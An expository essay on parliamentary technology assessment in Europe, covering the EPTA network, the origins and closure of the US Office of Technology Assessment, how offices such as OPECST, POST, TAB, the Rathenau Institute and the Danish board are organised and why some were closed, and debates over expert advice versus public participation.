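# Models of parliamentary technology assessment in the EPTA network

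## What is parliamentary technology assessment, and what does EPTA do?

Technology assessment (TA) is the study of a technology's likely effects on society, wanted and unwanted, and of the options for governing it. It is called parliamentary TA when the main client is a parliament. Members of parliament have to vote on subjects such as genetically modified crops, privacy in online government services and nanotechnology in medicine, and few of them have any training in these subjects. Parliamentary TA institutions explain to them what researchers know, where researchers are unsure, and what a parliament could do. In Europe, these institutions have had a common network since 1990, the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA).

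In 2011, the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB) published a study for the German parliament on what would happen if a large part of Germany lost electricity for a long time. Armin Grunwald, the philosopher who heads the office, recalls in *Science Advice to Parliaments* (Grunwald, 2026) that the result was alarming, with numerous deaths expected after just a few days. An electrical engineer can explain how a grid fails and how to restart it, but a technology assessment also has to examine the water, food, health care and data networks that depend on the grid. A parliament can pass laws and spend money to make these less fragile.

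Data alone cannot settle the right amount of money, which depends on what people value and what they would give up. Grunwald therefore wants technology assessment to lay out several paths into the future, based on different values and goals, rather than calculate the best one, and to leave the choice to politics. Such a path is usually called a policy option, meaning a course of action presented with its likely consequences but without a recommendation.

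EPTA's own definition, in *What is Technology Assessment?*, is looser. It comes from TAMI, a European research project of 2002 and 2003, and describes technology assessment as a "scientific, interactive and communicative process" that helps to form public and political opinion on science and technology in society. The definition covers both a short briefing for a committee and a weekend of debate among ordinary citizens, and EPTA's members disagree about how much of each they should do. EPTA adds that all its members have obligations towards parliaments, in full or in part.

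### The American original

The term "technology assessment" originated in the US Congress in the mid-1960s. In 1972 Congress passed the Technology Assessment Act, which created the first institution devoted to it, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA).

Into the 1960s, people in the industrial countries mostly expected technical progress to continue without limit. Pollution and the arms race raised doubts about this, and the environmental movement brought those doubts into politics. The Act's opening findings describe technology as growing in scale and having both beneficial and harmful effects. Congress concluded that policymakers had to anticipate these effects and consider them when making policy.

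Congress and the executive were also struggling over power. The president and the government departments had money, staff and full access to scientific knowledge, and Congress was falling further behind them. Congress wanted its own experts, because a legislature that must take the executive's word on whether a new reactor is safe or worth its price is in a poor position to check the executive. *Identity Shaping* (Hahn, Merz and Scherz, 2015) dates the open quarrel over access to technical advice to the late 1960s, a few years before the Act.

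The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had about 190 staff and cost over 22 million dollars a year. Hahn and her co-authors describe it as the first and largest parliamentary office of its kind. Its staff commissioned outside experts, often at universities, to gather information and make a first analysis, then combined the results into something Congress could use. The work was accompanied by reviews, hearings and workshops, some of which included interest groups. The large assessments went to congressional committees that had formally requested them.

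The office was designed mainly to be neutral. A Technology Assessment Board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats chose the topics, and a majority of the board had to approve each report, so neither party could push one through alone. The office's first report, in 1974, dealt with generic drugs and contained explicit policy recommendations. Later reports left them out, which Hahn and colleagues attribute to the need for board approval. This makes sense because members from both parties can agree that a report describes several options fairly, even when they could never agree on which one to take.

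The OTA closed in 1995, after the Republicans won both chambers of Congress in the 1994 elections. Led by Newt Gingrich, they had campaigned on the "Contract with America", which promised reforms within 100 days and a consolidated budget. Scholars still disagree about why the office was closed. Hahn and her co-authors cite Jathan Sadowski, who argues that it was closed because it would probably have obstructed Republican goals. They also cite Peter Blair, who points among other things to the lack of a mission that tied the office firmly into the routine of Congress. The two accounts are compatible, since a party in a hurry to cut spending will find it easier to cut an office that no fixed procedure depends on, especially if the office has been inconvenient. The evenly split board could keep one party from dominating the reports, but it could not protect the office once one party controlled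 the budget.

A department of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the body that audits federal spending for Congress, later took on technology assessment on a smaller scale.

### The idea reaches Europe

European politicians had been following the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The Bundestag debated a German equivalent as early as 1973, without result, and governments showed little interest in a single office for the whole European Community. But in the 1980s Denmark, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom all set up institutions for parliamentary technology assessment.

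The French office explains its origin in an account that Grunwald quotes. In the early 1980s, the French parliament debated the government's nuclear, space and cable programmes, concluded that it could not evaluate the government's decisions, and created its own structure to do so. The office makes the same argument about the balance of power as the Americans did, and hardly mentions the dangers of technology.

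It is less clear how much the Europeans copied from the OTA. Grunwald writes that the OTA's way of working is still a model, and Hahn and her co-authors also call it a role model. But Grunwald runs TAB, whose tasks follow the OTA's closely, and the other three worked at the institute that operates TAB, so they are judging from their experience of the European body that most resembles the OTA. Even they stress that the European bodies differ from the OTA in organisation, methods and mission.

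By 1990 there were enough of these bodies to form a network. Lord Kennet, who chaired the advisory board of Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), initiated it, and the President of the European Parliament, Enrique Barón Crespo, gave it his patronage.

Two lists of EPTA's six founders agree on five names: POST, TAB, the French parliamentary office OPECST, the Dutch Rathenau Institute, and the European Parliament's own body, STOA. For the sixth, Grunwald names the Norwegian Board of Technology, while Peissl and Barland, in *Cross-European Technology Assessment*, name the Danish Board of Technology. The sixth founder was the Danish board, since the Norwegian board dates from 1999 and cannot have helped found EPTA in 1990. Denmark first set up a board in 1986, according to *Parliamentary Technology Assessment in Europe*, EPTA's 2012 survey of its members. Barland also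 worked at the Norwegian board, so she is unlikely to have left it off the list by accident. Grunwald seems to have confused the two boards, which are both called *Teknologirådet* in their own countries. The Danish founder was the temporary board of 1986, which the Danish parliament replaced with a permanent one in 1995.

### Who belongs, and on what terms

The EPTA Council, the network's steering committee, consists of members of parliament or representatives of the member institutions' advisory boards. It decides how the members cooperate and who may join. The directors, who run the institutions from day to day, meet separately. Each year a different member holds the presidency, coordinates the network, and hosts the annual conference and the Council and directors' meetings. Members share the costs of meetings, common projects, the website and a database of their studies.

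EPTA's *Organisational rules* set the conditions for full membership. An institution must:

- operate in Europe, as the Council of Europe defines it;
- devote itself to technology assessment or related activities;
- serve a parliament;
- have its own budget and secretariat;
- have competence in questions with a scientific and technological side;
- apply in writing.

An institution that does not meet the membership requirements on location, budget and secretariat, or competence can still become an associate if it has a technology assessment programme and the means to carry it out. Every associate must also do technology assessment or something close to it, and serve a parliament. Associates take part in all the network's activities but have no vote in the Council.

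The list does not specify who should choose the topics or write the reports, whether citizens should take part, or whether the institution should sit inside parliament. A committee of elected politicians can meet every condition, and so can an independent institute with a professional staff. EPTA describes its members as ranging from permanent parliamentary committees and units in the parliamentary administration to independent institutions, and it does not rank them. The network coordinates and compares, and it can give a parliament examples of different models, but it does not prescribe one.

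EPTA's *Members* listed 14 full members and 10 associates in May 2026, and the list was unchanged in July. The full members serve the national parliaments of Austria, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, as well as the Catalan parliament and the European Parliament. Nine associates come from Chile, Denmark, Japan, Lithuania, Poland, Portugal, South Korea, the United States and the Belgian region of Wallonia, and the tenth is the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe.

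Most other published membership figures are out of date. The page with the organisational rules still lists 12 full members and 11 associates. Grunwald's 2026 article gives 13 and 12, which was correct in November 2021, when EPTA (2021) announced the admission of Spain and Lithuania. A year later, EPTA (2022) welcomed Luxembourg as a full member and Argentina as an associate, bringing the total to 27. The current membership list no longer includes Argentina, the Mexican office or the analytical department of Russia's upper house.

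EPTA also had 14 full members in 2012, but Austria, Spain and Luxembourg have since replaced Denmark, Flanders and Italy. The Danish case resembles the American one. Parliament abolished the board in 2012, and a private foundation, now an EPTA associate, carried on the work.

### What the members do together

Three or more members can start a common project, as long as it is open to the other members. Their boards examine the plan, and a meeting of the directors or the Council decides on it. Only the participants are responsible for the result, so the findings do not commit the whole network.

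Joint research has been difficult in practice. Peissl and Barland reviewed ten cross-border projects, some from EPTA and others funded by the European Parliament or the European Commission. The EPTA projects relied on members' own budgets and had no outside client. This was a particular weakness in the early ones, which were full research projects, such as a study of privacy and information technology that ran from 2004 to 2006. They tended to lose priority within each institution, and coordination became laborious. No member had international projects among its formal duties. Peissl and Barland both worked for institutions in the network and were arguing for more European money, so one would expect them to emphasize the lack of funds. But they were also describing their own network's failings, which makes the complaint easier to believe.

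The members chose a more modest approach. Somebody draws up a common set of questions, each institution answers them for its own country, and the result goes to the annual conference as background for the politicians there. An institution can do its part fairly quickly. This practice led to the joint report that EPTA now publishes each year, whose theme was AI and democracy in 2024 and the energy mix in 2025.

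For the 2026 cycle, Greece took over the presidency from France on 13 October 2025, at a ceremony in the Greek embassy in Paris. The directors met in Thessaloniki on 27 and 28 April 2026. According to EPTA's *Directors' Meeting in Thessaloniki 2026* (2026), they discussed changes in their institutions and their own use of AI tools, and set sustainable mobility as the theme of the year.

The Greek presidency then asked every country which laws and strategies govern urban mobility, which measures it has tried, whether there is evidence that they changed how people travel, how citizens and interest groups take part, and what the main difficulties ahead are. The Institute of Technology Assessment (ITA) answered for Austria. Its contribution to the joint report was to be brief, so ITA also planned a longer report of its own, with detailed references and more analysis. The joint report lets readers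 see quickly what a dozen or so countries are doing about the same problem, but anyone who wants to check the evidence behind a country's answer will probably have to go to the national institution.

The country reports were the basis for a synthesis for the conference, which took place in Athens on 2 and 3 November 2026 together with the Council meeting. In Athens, Greece handed the presidency for 2027 to Luxembourg (EPTA, 2026). Greece's EPTA member is a standing committee of politicians, while Luxembourg's is the *Cellule scientifique*, a research service inside the Chamber of Deputies. The service has existed only since 2021 and, according to EPTA's *Luxembourg*, has eight members.

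## Who controls the work in each kind of office?

EPTA's members, including the five offices below, differ in who funds them, picks their topics, does the research and approves the results, and in who, if anyone, can close them. *Embracing Variety* (Ganzevles, van Est and Nentwich, 2014) puts the American OTA at ten to fifteen times the size of the average European office, which implies that the average European office has 13 to 19 people. Most of the published detail on procedures comes from the offices' own staff, and some of it dates from 2012 or 2017.

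### France: members of parliament write the reports

The French office, OPECST, is a committee of 18 members of the National Assembly and 18 senators. The two chambers pay for it and send it its topics. According to EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* (January 2017), which collects the offices' descriptions of themselves, OPECST then appoints one or more rapporteurs, always from among its own members and sometimes one from each chamber.

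The rapporteur starts with a feasibility study, which covers what researchers already know, which questions are worth pursuing, whether results can arrive in time and what the work will need. The members of OPECST then discuss it. They usually go ahead with a full study, sometimes change its scope, as when a study of biofuels grew to cover other non-food farm products, and very rarely drop the subject. The rapporteur holds hearings, visits firms and installations, and listens to trade unions, professional bodies and environmental and consumer groups. A parliamentary civil servant helps throughout, and the rapporteur can hire consultants or a group of outside specialists. But the rapporteur, a politician, writes the conclusions, and may go beyond the experts' views and recommend a course of action.

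OPECST's rapporteurs have the same powers as the members who scrutinise the state's finances. They can investigate any state agency directly and see any document except those concerning military matters or state security. If they run into difficulties, they can ask for the powers of a parliamentary committee of inquiry.

At the end of a study, OPECST's members decide whether to publish the report and how much of the hearings and the experts' contributions to publish with it. Politicians therefore control which evidence is published as well as the conclusions, although EPTA describes these decisions as mostly unanimous.

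The founders probably had politicians do the analysis themselves because their complaint was that parliament could not evaluate the government's big technology programmes. Leaving the analysis to scientists and only the conclusions to politicians, as the Germans later did, would not have changed that. A member who can demand an agency's papers can also check the government better than a researcher who has to ask for them. This explanation is an inference from the founders' complaint and the rapporteurs' powers, since the founders' own short account does not discuss splitting the work.

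Grunwald describes the French model as one in which politics comes first and uses science for its own purposes. He runs an office built on the opposite principle, so he is not a neutral observer, but the French procedure supports his description. The arrangement does give OPECST some protection from closure. An Act created it in 1983, so closing it would take another Act, and members would have to vote to give up their own powers of investigation.

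### United Kingdom: a professional staff inside parliament

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) works inside parliament, which pays its staff. The subjects of its briefings are chosen by a board of members of both Houses, outside scientists and parliamentary officials. The politicians then mostly leave the work to the staff.

POST's best-known product is the POSTnote, a briefing of about four pages that a member of the British parliament can read on the way to a debate. The author talks to researchers, officials, companies and campaign groups, and outside experts review the draft. A POSTnote explains the evidence and the disagreements but does not recommend a policy. An OPECST report is a larger project that can involve many months of hearings and travel.

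POST does all its research in-house, and visiting fellows do much of it. They are doctoral and postdoctoral researchers who usually stay for three months and either write a POSTnote or help a parliamentary committee. EPTA had counted well over 100 of them when it compiled its table. Charitable foundations, learned societies, research councils and universities pay for the fellowships. Parliament therefore gets a good deal of research cheaply, but the amount depends on outside funders, who may also favour some subjects over others. The main safeguards against the funders' preferences are the board's control over topics and the outside review.

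Both Houses made POST permanent in 2001, and they could close it. The government does not control POST's budget. Parliament can also influence what POST works on without changing its structure. In 2007, a Commons committee recommended that POST lead a greater effort on long-term issues, and POST did more work on them, often with the government's foresight staff.

### Germany: a contract every five years

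The Bundestag pays for TAB but contracts out its operation. Every five years it invites research institutions to bid. The Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) in Karlsruhe has won every time since 1990, with changing plans and often different partners.

This unusual arrangement began as a compromise. *TA Practices in Europe* (Ganzevles and van Est, 2012), a comparison written with staff of the offices, traces the argument through the 1980s. The Social Democrats wanted a scientific unit in the parliamentary administration, and the Greens wanted an academy that would serve as a platform for public debate. Both plans involved 40 to 50 researchers. German employers feared a bureaucracy that would hold up innovation, while the Greens feared that technology assessment would merely help sell new technology to the public. In 1989 the majority voted for the Christian Democrats'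 proposal, a small unit outside the parliamentary administration, directed by a committee. The first contract ran for only three years so that parliament could change course if the experiment went badly.

TAB's client is the Bundestag's committee for education, research and technology assessment. Each party names one of its members as rapporteur for technology assessment. German rapporteurs follow the projects and keep the committee in touch with TAB, but they do not write the reports.

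About every 18 months, the committee invites all the other committees and the parliamentary groups to propose topics. Grunwald reports that recent rounds have produced 40 to 50 requests, while TAB has the resources for about 12 projects. TAB's staff assess the requests for scientific merit, practical difficulty and cost, and propose a programme. The committee then debates the proposal, sometimes changes it, and must adopt it by consensus.

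The consensus rule matters because the parties that support the German government also hold the majority on the committees. With a simple majority vote, they could reject any topic likely to embarrass a minister. The consensus rule lets the opposition get its topics onto the programme. But any party can also delay a topic, so the most divisive questions may be the least likely to be chosen. Grunwald suspects that TAB's balanced programme makes its work less attractive to the media.

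Once the committee has settled the topics, the scientists take over. TAB advises the committee on which outside experts or institutes to commission, evaluates what they deliver, and writes the final report, which usually includes several policy options. According to EPTA, TAB often brings members of parliament and experts together in workshops so that members can learn about interim findings before the report is finished.

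A project formally ends when the committee approves the report. By approving it, the committee confirms only that TAB has delivered what parliament commissioned, so a party can accept a report on nuclear fusion as properly done and still reject every option in it. The political argument over the findings comes afterwards. If approval meant agreement, the parties would have a strong reason to bargain over the text before approving it.

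The contract also protects TAB from its operator. ITAS belongs to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, a large research university with its own interests in research funding. The head of TAB takes no instructions from the university's leadership when running the office, so that the university cannot use TAB to lobby the Bundestag. This protection is limited because Grunwald heads both TAB and ITAS, and he is still aware of his employer's interests even if it cannot give him orders.

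The Bundestag can end the arrangement by not issuing another contract. In 2023 it unanimously approved the current contract, which secures TAB until 2028. But TAB has to introduce itself again after every election, because 60 to 80 percent of committee members are new and most of them have never heard of it.

### The Netherlands: an institute outside parliament

The Dutch government funds the Rathenau Institute, which belongs to the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences. No sitting member of parliament serves on the institute's board, which decides on the work programme. The institute's own researchers do most of the work, and the institute publishes the results without asking parliament for approval.

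Because no parliamentary committee commissions its studies, the Rathenau Institute has to find its own readers. According to EPTA, its staff appear as expert witnesses at parliamentary hearings, organise round tables and meet policymakers to get subjects onto the political agenda. They also write and speak regularly in the national media. The institute can investigate problems that no party has asked about, a freedom that TAB mostly lacks, but there may be nobody in parliament waiting for the results.

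Grunwald takes the connection with the academy as a sign of scientific independence. That connection keeps politicians from influencing the text, but the money comes from the government, whose policies the institute examines. If a minister wanted to cut the grant, the institute would need defenders in a parliament that has no seat on its board, which is roughly what happened in Denmark.

### Denmark: from public board to private foundation

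The Danish Board of Technology began in the mid-1980s under the supervision of a special parliamentary committee. When parliament made the board permanent in 1995, it abolished that committee and put the board under the administration of the research ministry. Parliament's ordinary research committee became the board's contact. The Danish constitution strictly separates parliament and government, and Ganzevles and van Est explain that parliament was therefore not supposed to have institutions attached to it directly. The minister chose the chairman and three of the other ten governors, and appointed the rest on the recommendation of unions, employers, local authorities and other organisations.

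The governors, not parliament, chose the topics. Each autumn anyone could suggest one, and the governors selected four to seven from the 50 to 200 suggestions. They asked whether there was a problem to solve, whether the timing was right and whether somebody needed the answer. The nine project managers then organised the work with groups of outside experts or with ordinary citizens. Ida-Elisabeth Andersen, a senior manager, considered it very important that the board could decide on an issue without asking parliament.

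The state paid the board about 10 million kroner a year (1.4 million euros), and projects for other clients brought in about the same amount. In 2001 a new right-wing government put the board on a list of bodies to close. Parliament rescued it, but with a much smaller budget. In November 2011 the parliamentary research committee negotiated an increase in research spending and abolished the board's grant to help pay for it.

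The ministry had funded the board for many years, but it argued that the money should go to strategic research and that the board did not do research, as Leonhard Hennen and Linda Nierling recount in ITAS's *TA as an Institutionalized Practice* (2015). The board's grant came from a budget for which it had to compete with laboratories, and it was bound to lose when judged by their standards.

The board probably lost its grant because parliament had come to need it less. Danish politics had hardened into two blocs, which made the parties less interested in assessments that might help them find common ground. Over the previous five years they had asked for far fewer of the hearings that made the board visible in parliament. Hostility from the right does not explain the decision, because a government of the Social Democrats, the Social Liberals and the Socialist People's Party had taken office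 in October 2011, only weeks before the grant ended. The three politicians who had pushed the board through parliament in the 1980s came from these same parties.

The wider public did not come to the board's defence. Horst (2014), in *On the weakness of strong ties*, suggests that this may have been an unintended result of the board's success in becoming established, because people could take public debate about technology for granted once an official body was in charge of it. The money had already gone when the government consulted on the bill to abolish the board, but the board's own side recalls a stronger response from Denmark and abroad than any decision-maker had expected. Both accounts may be right, since consultations are answered by organisations that know such a board, not by most voters.

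It did help to save the work. A private foundation took over on 20 June 2012, with about 1 million euros from the state to cover transition costs and an expected deficit in the first two years. Since then the foundation has had to fund itself through commissioned projects, research grants and voluntary contributions. Under its founding rules, parliament may appoint one member of the governing board. EPTA now lists the foundation only as an associate.

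### The five offices compared

| Office | Who pays | Who picks the topics | Who does the research | Who approves the result | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPECST | Both chambers | The chambers and their committees | Members, with staff and hired experts | OPECST's members, who decide on publication | Parliament, by a new Act |
| POST | Parliament; outside bodies pay the fellows | Its board | Staff and fellows | POST, after outside review | Both Houses |
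| TAB | The Bundestag | The research committee, by consensus | TAB's staff and outside experts | The committee, without endorsing the content | The Bundestag, when the contract runs out |
| Rathenau Institute | The government | Its own board | Its own researchers | The institute | The government, by withdrawing the grant |
| Danish board, until 2012 | The research ministry and project clients | Its governors | Staff with experts or citizens | The board | Parliament |
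| Danish foundation, since 2012 | Clients and research funders | The foundation and its clients | Staff with experts or citizens | The foundation | No politician, but it can run out of money |

### The Flemish closure, and what protects an office

An office closer to parliament is not necessarily safer, though the Danish case might suggest it is. On 24 October 2011, a few weeks before the Danish decision, the Flemish parliament decided to close its own office, the Institute Society and Technology (IST), at the end of 2012.

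IST was very close to parliament. It worked in the parliament building, and parliament had voted for it unanimously in 2000 and paid nearly all of its budget, about 1.3 million euros a year towards the end. Eight of its 16 board members were politicians, and every party had a seat. Three independent academics evaluated it favourably after its first five years.

In November 2010 the parliament's leadership set up a working group to review IST and two other bodies attached to parliament. The Green representative walked out the following May, complaining that the others had made up their minds too early. All the other parties approved IST's closure. They argued that a parliament should not pay for research that others could do better, whereas the Danish ministry had cut the board's grant because it did not do research. Hennen and Nierling attribute this contrast to technology assessment being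 partly science and partly policy advice. Critics can therefore always fault such an office for doing too much research or too little. Since the two cuts were justified on opposite grounds, the stated reasons probably mattered less than the wish to save money.

Party politics played some part in Flanders. The 2009 election had moved the parliament to the right, and some members saw IST as a project of the Social Democrats and the Greens, who had done most to create it. Pierre Delvenne and his co-authors argue in the same ITAS collection that this is a general problem. Offices present themselves as neutral, but in many countries left-wing parties had a key role in founding them, and the preference for wider participation in decisions is political. This argument fits Flanders better than Denmark, where the founding parties were in government when the board lost its grant.

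Because IST depended on parliament and feared cuts, it also avoided provocative contributions to public debate and stuck to reports, policy recommendations and its website. This caution became a drawback when it needed help. Its former director, Robby Berloznik, said afterwards that "independence also means that nobody will defend you when you are in trouble". Parliament first planned to hand the advisory work to a committee of members and scientists, but soon dropped the idea. In July 2012 the Flemish government decided to move the research and a large part of the budget to VITO, a technology research institute.

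Neither distance from parliament nor a legal basis (an Act for Denmark's board, a decree for the Flemish institute, IST) protected these two offices. IST began with support from all parties, but most of those that voted to create it later agreed to close it. TAB has an advantage because its five-year contract makes the Bundestag renew its support regularly, although the Bundestag can also end that support at each renewal. Regular use by members probably protects an office better than any of these arrangements. OPECST's members would lose a tool that they use themselves, while Danish members had been asking for far fewer hearings in the years before the cut. Outside income did not save the Danish board's grant, but it supported the staff afterwards. IST earned only 3 to 4 percent of its budget from other sources, too little to support its staff in the same way.

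## Should an assessment advise members or organise a public debate?

TAB writes reports for committees of the Bundestag. The Danish Board of Technology also commissioned expert studies, but it became known for asking ordinary citizens to judge a technology. Thomas Petermann, TAB's deputy head from 1990 to 2011, named these two approaches in 2000, and later authors have built on his distinction.

In instrumental assessment, experts analyse a technology and present members of parliament with options. Interactive assessment, which Petermann called "discursive", also brings in citizens and interest groups and aims to inform public debate. According to *Nanotechnology in the framework of Parliamentary Technology Assessment* (Delvenne, 2008), an instrumental office usually sits inside parliament, works only for members and their committees, and relies mainly on scientific sources. An interactive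 office also has parliament as one of its main clients, but it works for the public too and sometimes advises the government.

According to *Shaping the impact* (Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez, 2003), which surveyed the offices' directors, instrumental and interactive offices succeed in different ways. An instrumental office succeeds when members trust its reports, think of them as their own and use them to reach or defend a decision. To keep that trust, it has to stay loyal to parliament, so it can hardly rally outsiders against the majority. An interactive office succeeds when it shows who disagrees about what, gets opponents talking or starts a wider debate. It can build support outside parliament, but members feel less attached to its results.

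The authors mostly agree on which office belongs where:

| Office | Petermann | Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez | Delvenne |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPECST (France) | Instrumental | Instrumental | Instrumental |
| STOA (European Parliament) | Instrumental | Instrumental | Instrumental |
| POST (United Kingdom) | Instrumental | Instrumental | – |
| TAB (Germany) | Combination of both | Instrumental | – |
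| Flemish institute | – | Instrumental | – |
| Danish board | Interactive | Interactive | Interactive |
| Rathenau Institute (Netherlands) | Interactive | Interactive | – |
| TA-SWISS (Switzerland) | – | Interactive | – |

Petermann called TAB, his own office, a combination. Grunwald recalls that politicians did not at first want TAB to actively explain science to the public, so "instrumental" is probably the better label for its early years. The Flemish institute is also hard to classify. Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez call it instrumental because parliament was its main client, but they also note that its mission included promoting public debate.

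According to Delvenne, the two Spanish researchers had come to think by 2005 that the labels were partly misleading. An office that organises public debate also helps parliament debate, and a report written for members can start an argument in the newspapers. They proposed sorting offices by who takes part in the work. A "political" office relies on members of parliament, a "technocratic" one adds permanent experts, and a "social" one adds the public.

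### Three reports on nanotechnology

Delvenne, who was then a trainee at STOA, applied these ideas to a report on nanotechnology from each of three offices. For OPECST, two French senators consulted scientists and companies and wrote a report in 2004 on nanoscience and medical progress. They concluded that the technology would improve health and called for more expertise. For STOA, a researcher from ITAS asked in 2007 whether nanotechnology could replace hazardous chemicals. He read the literature, interviewed experts and had a workshop of specialists check his findings. He examined uses such as coatings and flame retardants in detail, and concluded that nanotechnology would probably not replace many more hazardous chemicals.

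In 2004 the Danish board used a questionnaire and group interviews to ask 29 citizens what they hoped for and feared from nanotechnology. Its report dealt mainly with ethics and risk and contained little science, so a member of parliament would have learned little from it about whether a particular coating was safe. But members could not use the STOA study to find out which uses the public might reject, because it left out ethics.

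All three offices involved outsiders, but in different ways. The French senators consulted people in order to write a better report, and STOA passed expert findings on to politicians and the public. The Danish board made the citizens' opinions the subject of the report. Even the American OTA, the model for instrumental assessment, had advisory panels. By one account that Delvenne cites, at least two-thirds of the panel members were not academics but came from business, environmental groups and trade unions. The panels helped define the problem and review the work, but OTA's staff wrote the report.

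### A Danish consensus conference

In a consensus conference, the citizens write the conclusions themselves. The Danish board held its first one in 1987, on gene technology in industry and agriculture. It took the name from American medical conferences where specialists tried to agree on the value of a treatment, and put lay people in the specialists' place. In the form that the board later settled on, a conference runs as follows:

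1. The board invites citizens to apply and picks about 14 of different ages, occupations and regions. It leaves out specialists in the subject and people who represent an interest group.
2. The panel reads an introduction to the subject and meets for two weekends. It decides which questions it wants answered and has a say in choosing the experts.
3. At a public conference of three or four days, experts with differing views answer the questions, and the panel cross-examines them.
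4. The panel withdraws to write a final document with its assessment and recommendations, and looks for as much agreement as it can reach.
5. The panel reads the document aloud. Experts may correct factual errors but may not change the judgements. The document then goes to parliament and the press.

After the 1987 conference, the Danish parliament kept gene technology on animals out of the first state research programme for biotechnology. Nobody can say how the parties would have voted without the panel, though supporters of the method often cite the decision as a direct effect. Parliament had passed a law on gene technology only the year before, so the parties were already arguing about it. A later report by the board on food and genes was followed by a political debate and a law on genetically modified food, but the board's staff told Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez that it was very hard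 to attribute the law to their work.

Fourteen unelected volunteers cannot speak for a country. The case for listening to them is that they have time to study the subject, have no career or product to protect, and may ask questions that specialists have stopped asking.

### Location and method are separate questions

Researchers usually classify offices by their distance from parliament. In the committee model, members direct the work, as in France and Finland. In the office model, a professional staff works for parliament, as at POST and TAB. In the independent institute model, an organisation outside parliament, such as the Rathenau Institute, serves both parliament and the public. Ganzevles and colleagues find versions of this scheme in several earlier studies, along with a general expectation that offices farther from parliament will involve more people and use a wider range of methods.

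An institute's closeness to parliament does not always determine whether it involves the public. The Danish board held its first consensus conference while a special parliamentary committee still supervised it. The Flemish institute was housed in the parliament building but organised technology festivals and citizen participation. Austria's ITA belongs to the Academy of Sciences, outside parliament, yet for years it mainly studied participatory events that others had organised, and only later began to involve citizens regularly itself (van Est, Nentwich and colleagues, 2016, *Seeing Technology Assessment with New Eyes*).

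An office can also change its method from one project to the next. The Danish board brought in a wide range of experts for a quite ordinary instrumental assessment of nanotechnology and toxicology. An office's location determines who can give it orders or cut its budget, but not whose knowledge goes into a report.

### What "independent" leaves out

Ganzevles and colleagues also object to the word "independent". They worked in PACITA, a European project that ran from 2011 to 2015 to spread technology assessment to more countries. In the usual classification, "independent" means only that parliament does not control the institute. But the Norwegian, Swiss and Dutch (Rathenau) institutes all depend on government money, and the Dutch and Norwegian governments also appoint the committees that evaluate their institutes. Rinie van Est, who co-wrote the article, works at the Rathenau Institute and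 had little to gain from calling its label misleading.

PACITA's alternative describes an office by its ties to four "spheres", which are parliament, government, science and society. It covers nine points where people from these spheres can be involved. Three concern the institution (its clients, funding and evaluators), three the organisation (its board, work programme and staff), and three the individual project (its team, participants, and advisers or reviewers). At each point, an office divides 100 percent among the four spheres. The overall result is the simple average of the nine points.

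Here is an invented office that works mainly for parliament, with government money:

| Point of involvement | Parliament | Government | Science | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | 60 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Funding | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Evaluation | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Board | 0 | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| Work programme | 20 | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| Staff | 0 | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| Project team | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
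| Project participants | 10 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| Advisers and reviewers | 0 | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| **Average** | **10** | **20** | **50** | **20** |

The table shows dependence that the label "independent" would hide, but the equal weights understate it. The government pays for everything and could close this office by stopping the money. Yet funding adds only 11 points to the government's average, as much as scientists would get for reviewing all the drafts.

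Each sphere can be either in or out of the final description. That gives four combinations with a single sphere, six with two, four with three and one with all four, 15 in total. PACITA found five of them in use:

- Mainly parliament: France, Finland and the European Parliament.
- Parliament and science: Germany, the United Kingdom and Catalonia.
- Parliament, science and society: Flanders until 2012, and the Danish foundation since then.
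- Science and government: Austria at the time.
- All four spheres: the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland.

The offices chose their own percentages. The researchers compared the answers with detailed descriptions of eight countries and regions, and the project partners commented on them in several rounds, but many of those partners were the offices. The article also gives no cut-off below which a sphere is left out of an office's label. Government and society have small ties to POST, for example, and its label leaves them out. Without a cut-off, the invented office could belong with the Netherlands or in a group that leaves parliament out. The percentages are therefore more useful for asking an office about its ties than for ranking it against others.

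### Experts, politicians and the public

Choosing a method involves deciding who should judge a technology. Grunwald traces the field's answer to the American philosopher John Dewey, who wrote in 1927 that people's actions have indirect consequences for others. For example, a farmer and a manufacturer may agree on the price of a pesticide that ends up in the neighbours' drinking water. For Dewey, the main task of politics is to regulate such consequences, and a "public" consists of people who share an awareness of them. In a democracy, everyone should be considered capable of helping to decide the rules.

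The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas developed this into a theory of scientific advice. He rejected both the technocratic view, in which experts find the right answer and politicians carry it out, and the "decisionist" view, in which politicians choose the goals and experts supply the means. In his "pragmatist" model, politicians commission research to meet practical needs and experts advise them, but this exchange should only prepare for a discussion among the citizens themselves.

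TAB draws on this model in its rule that scientists supply the options and politicians choose among them. The rule is meant to stop politicians from ordering convenient results and scientists from presenting policy decisions as advice. It differs from the decisionist view because the exchange goes both ways. TAB sometimes does a preliminary study, after which members can change the question.

In this arrangement, however, citizens mostly just read the finished report. Dewey and Habermas seem to want them to do more, and on that point the consensus conference is closer to the theory. But it also breaks TAB's rule, because an unelected lay panel passes judgement. The conference is compatible with the rule if members treat the panel's document as one piece of advice among others and make the decision themselves, as the Danish parliament did. Grunwald admits that the pragmatist model is an ideal.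 In practice, lobbyists and parties try to use technology assessments in their own struggles.

### Can an assessment be neutral?

TAB's rule assumes that experts can set out the options without taking sides. Delvenne and his colleague Céline Parotte called this neutrality a myth in the title of a 2019 article. In *TA and democratic theories*, they start from the field's commitment to rational argument in science and democracy, which hardly anyone in the field disputes but which is also a political position. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe, whom Grunwald cites, has criticised theorists of deliberation for overlooking power, and someone who shares her view may doubt that a well-run discussion is as fair as it looks. The choice of what a study covers also involves values. STOA's report recommended no policy, but by leaving out the ethics of nanotechnology it favoured questions that chemists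 could answer.

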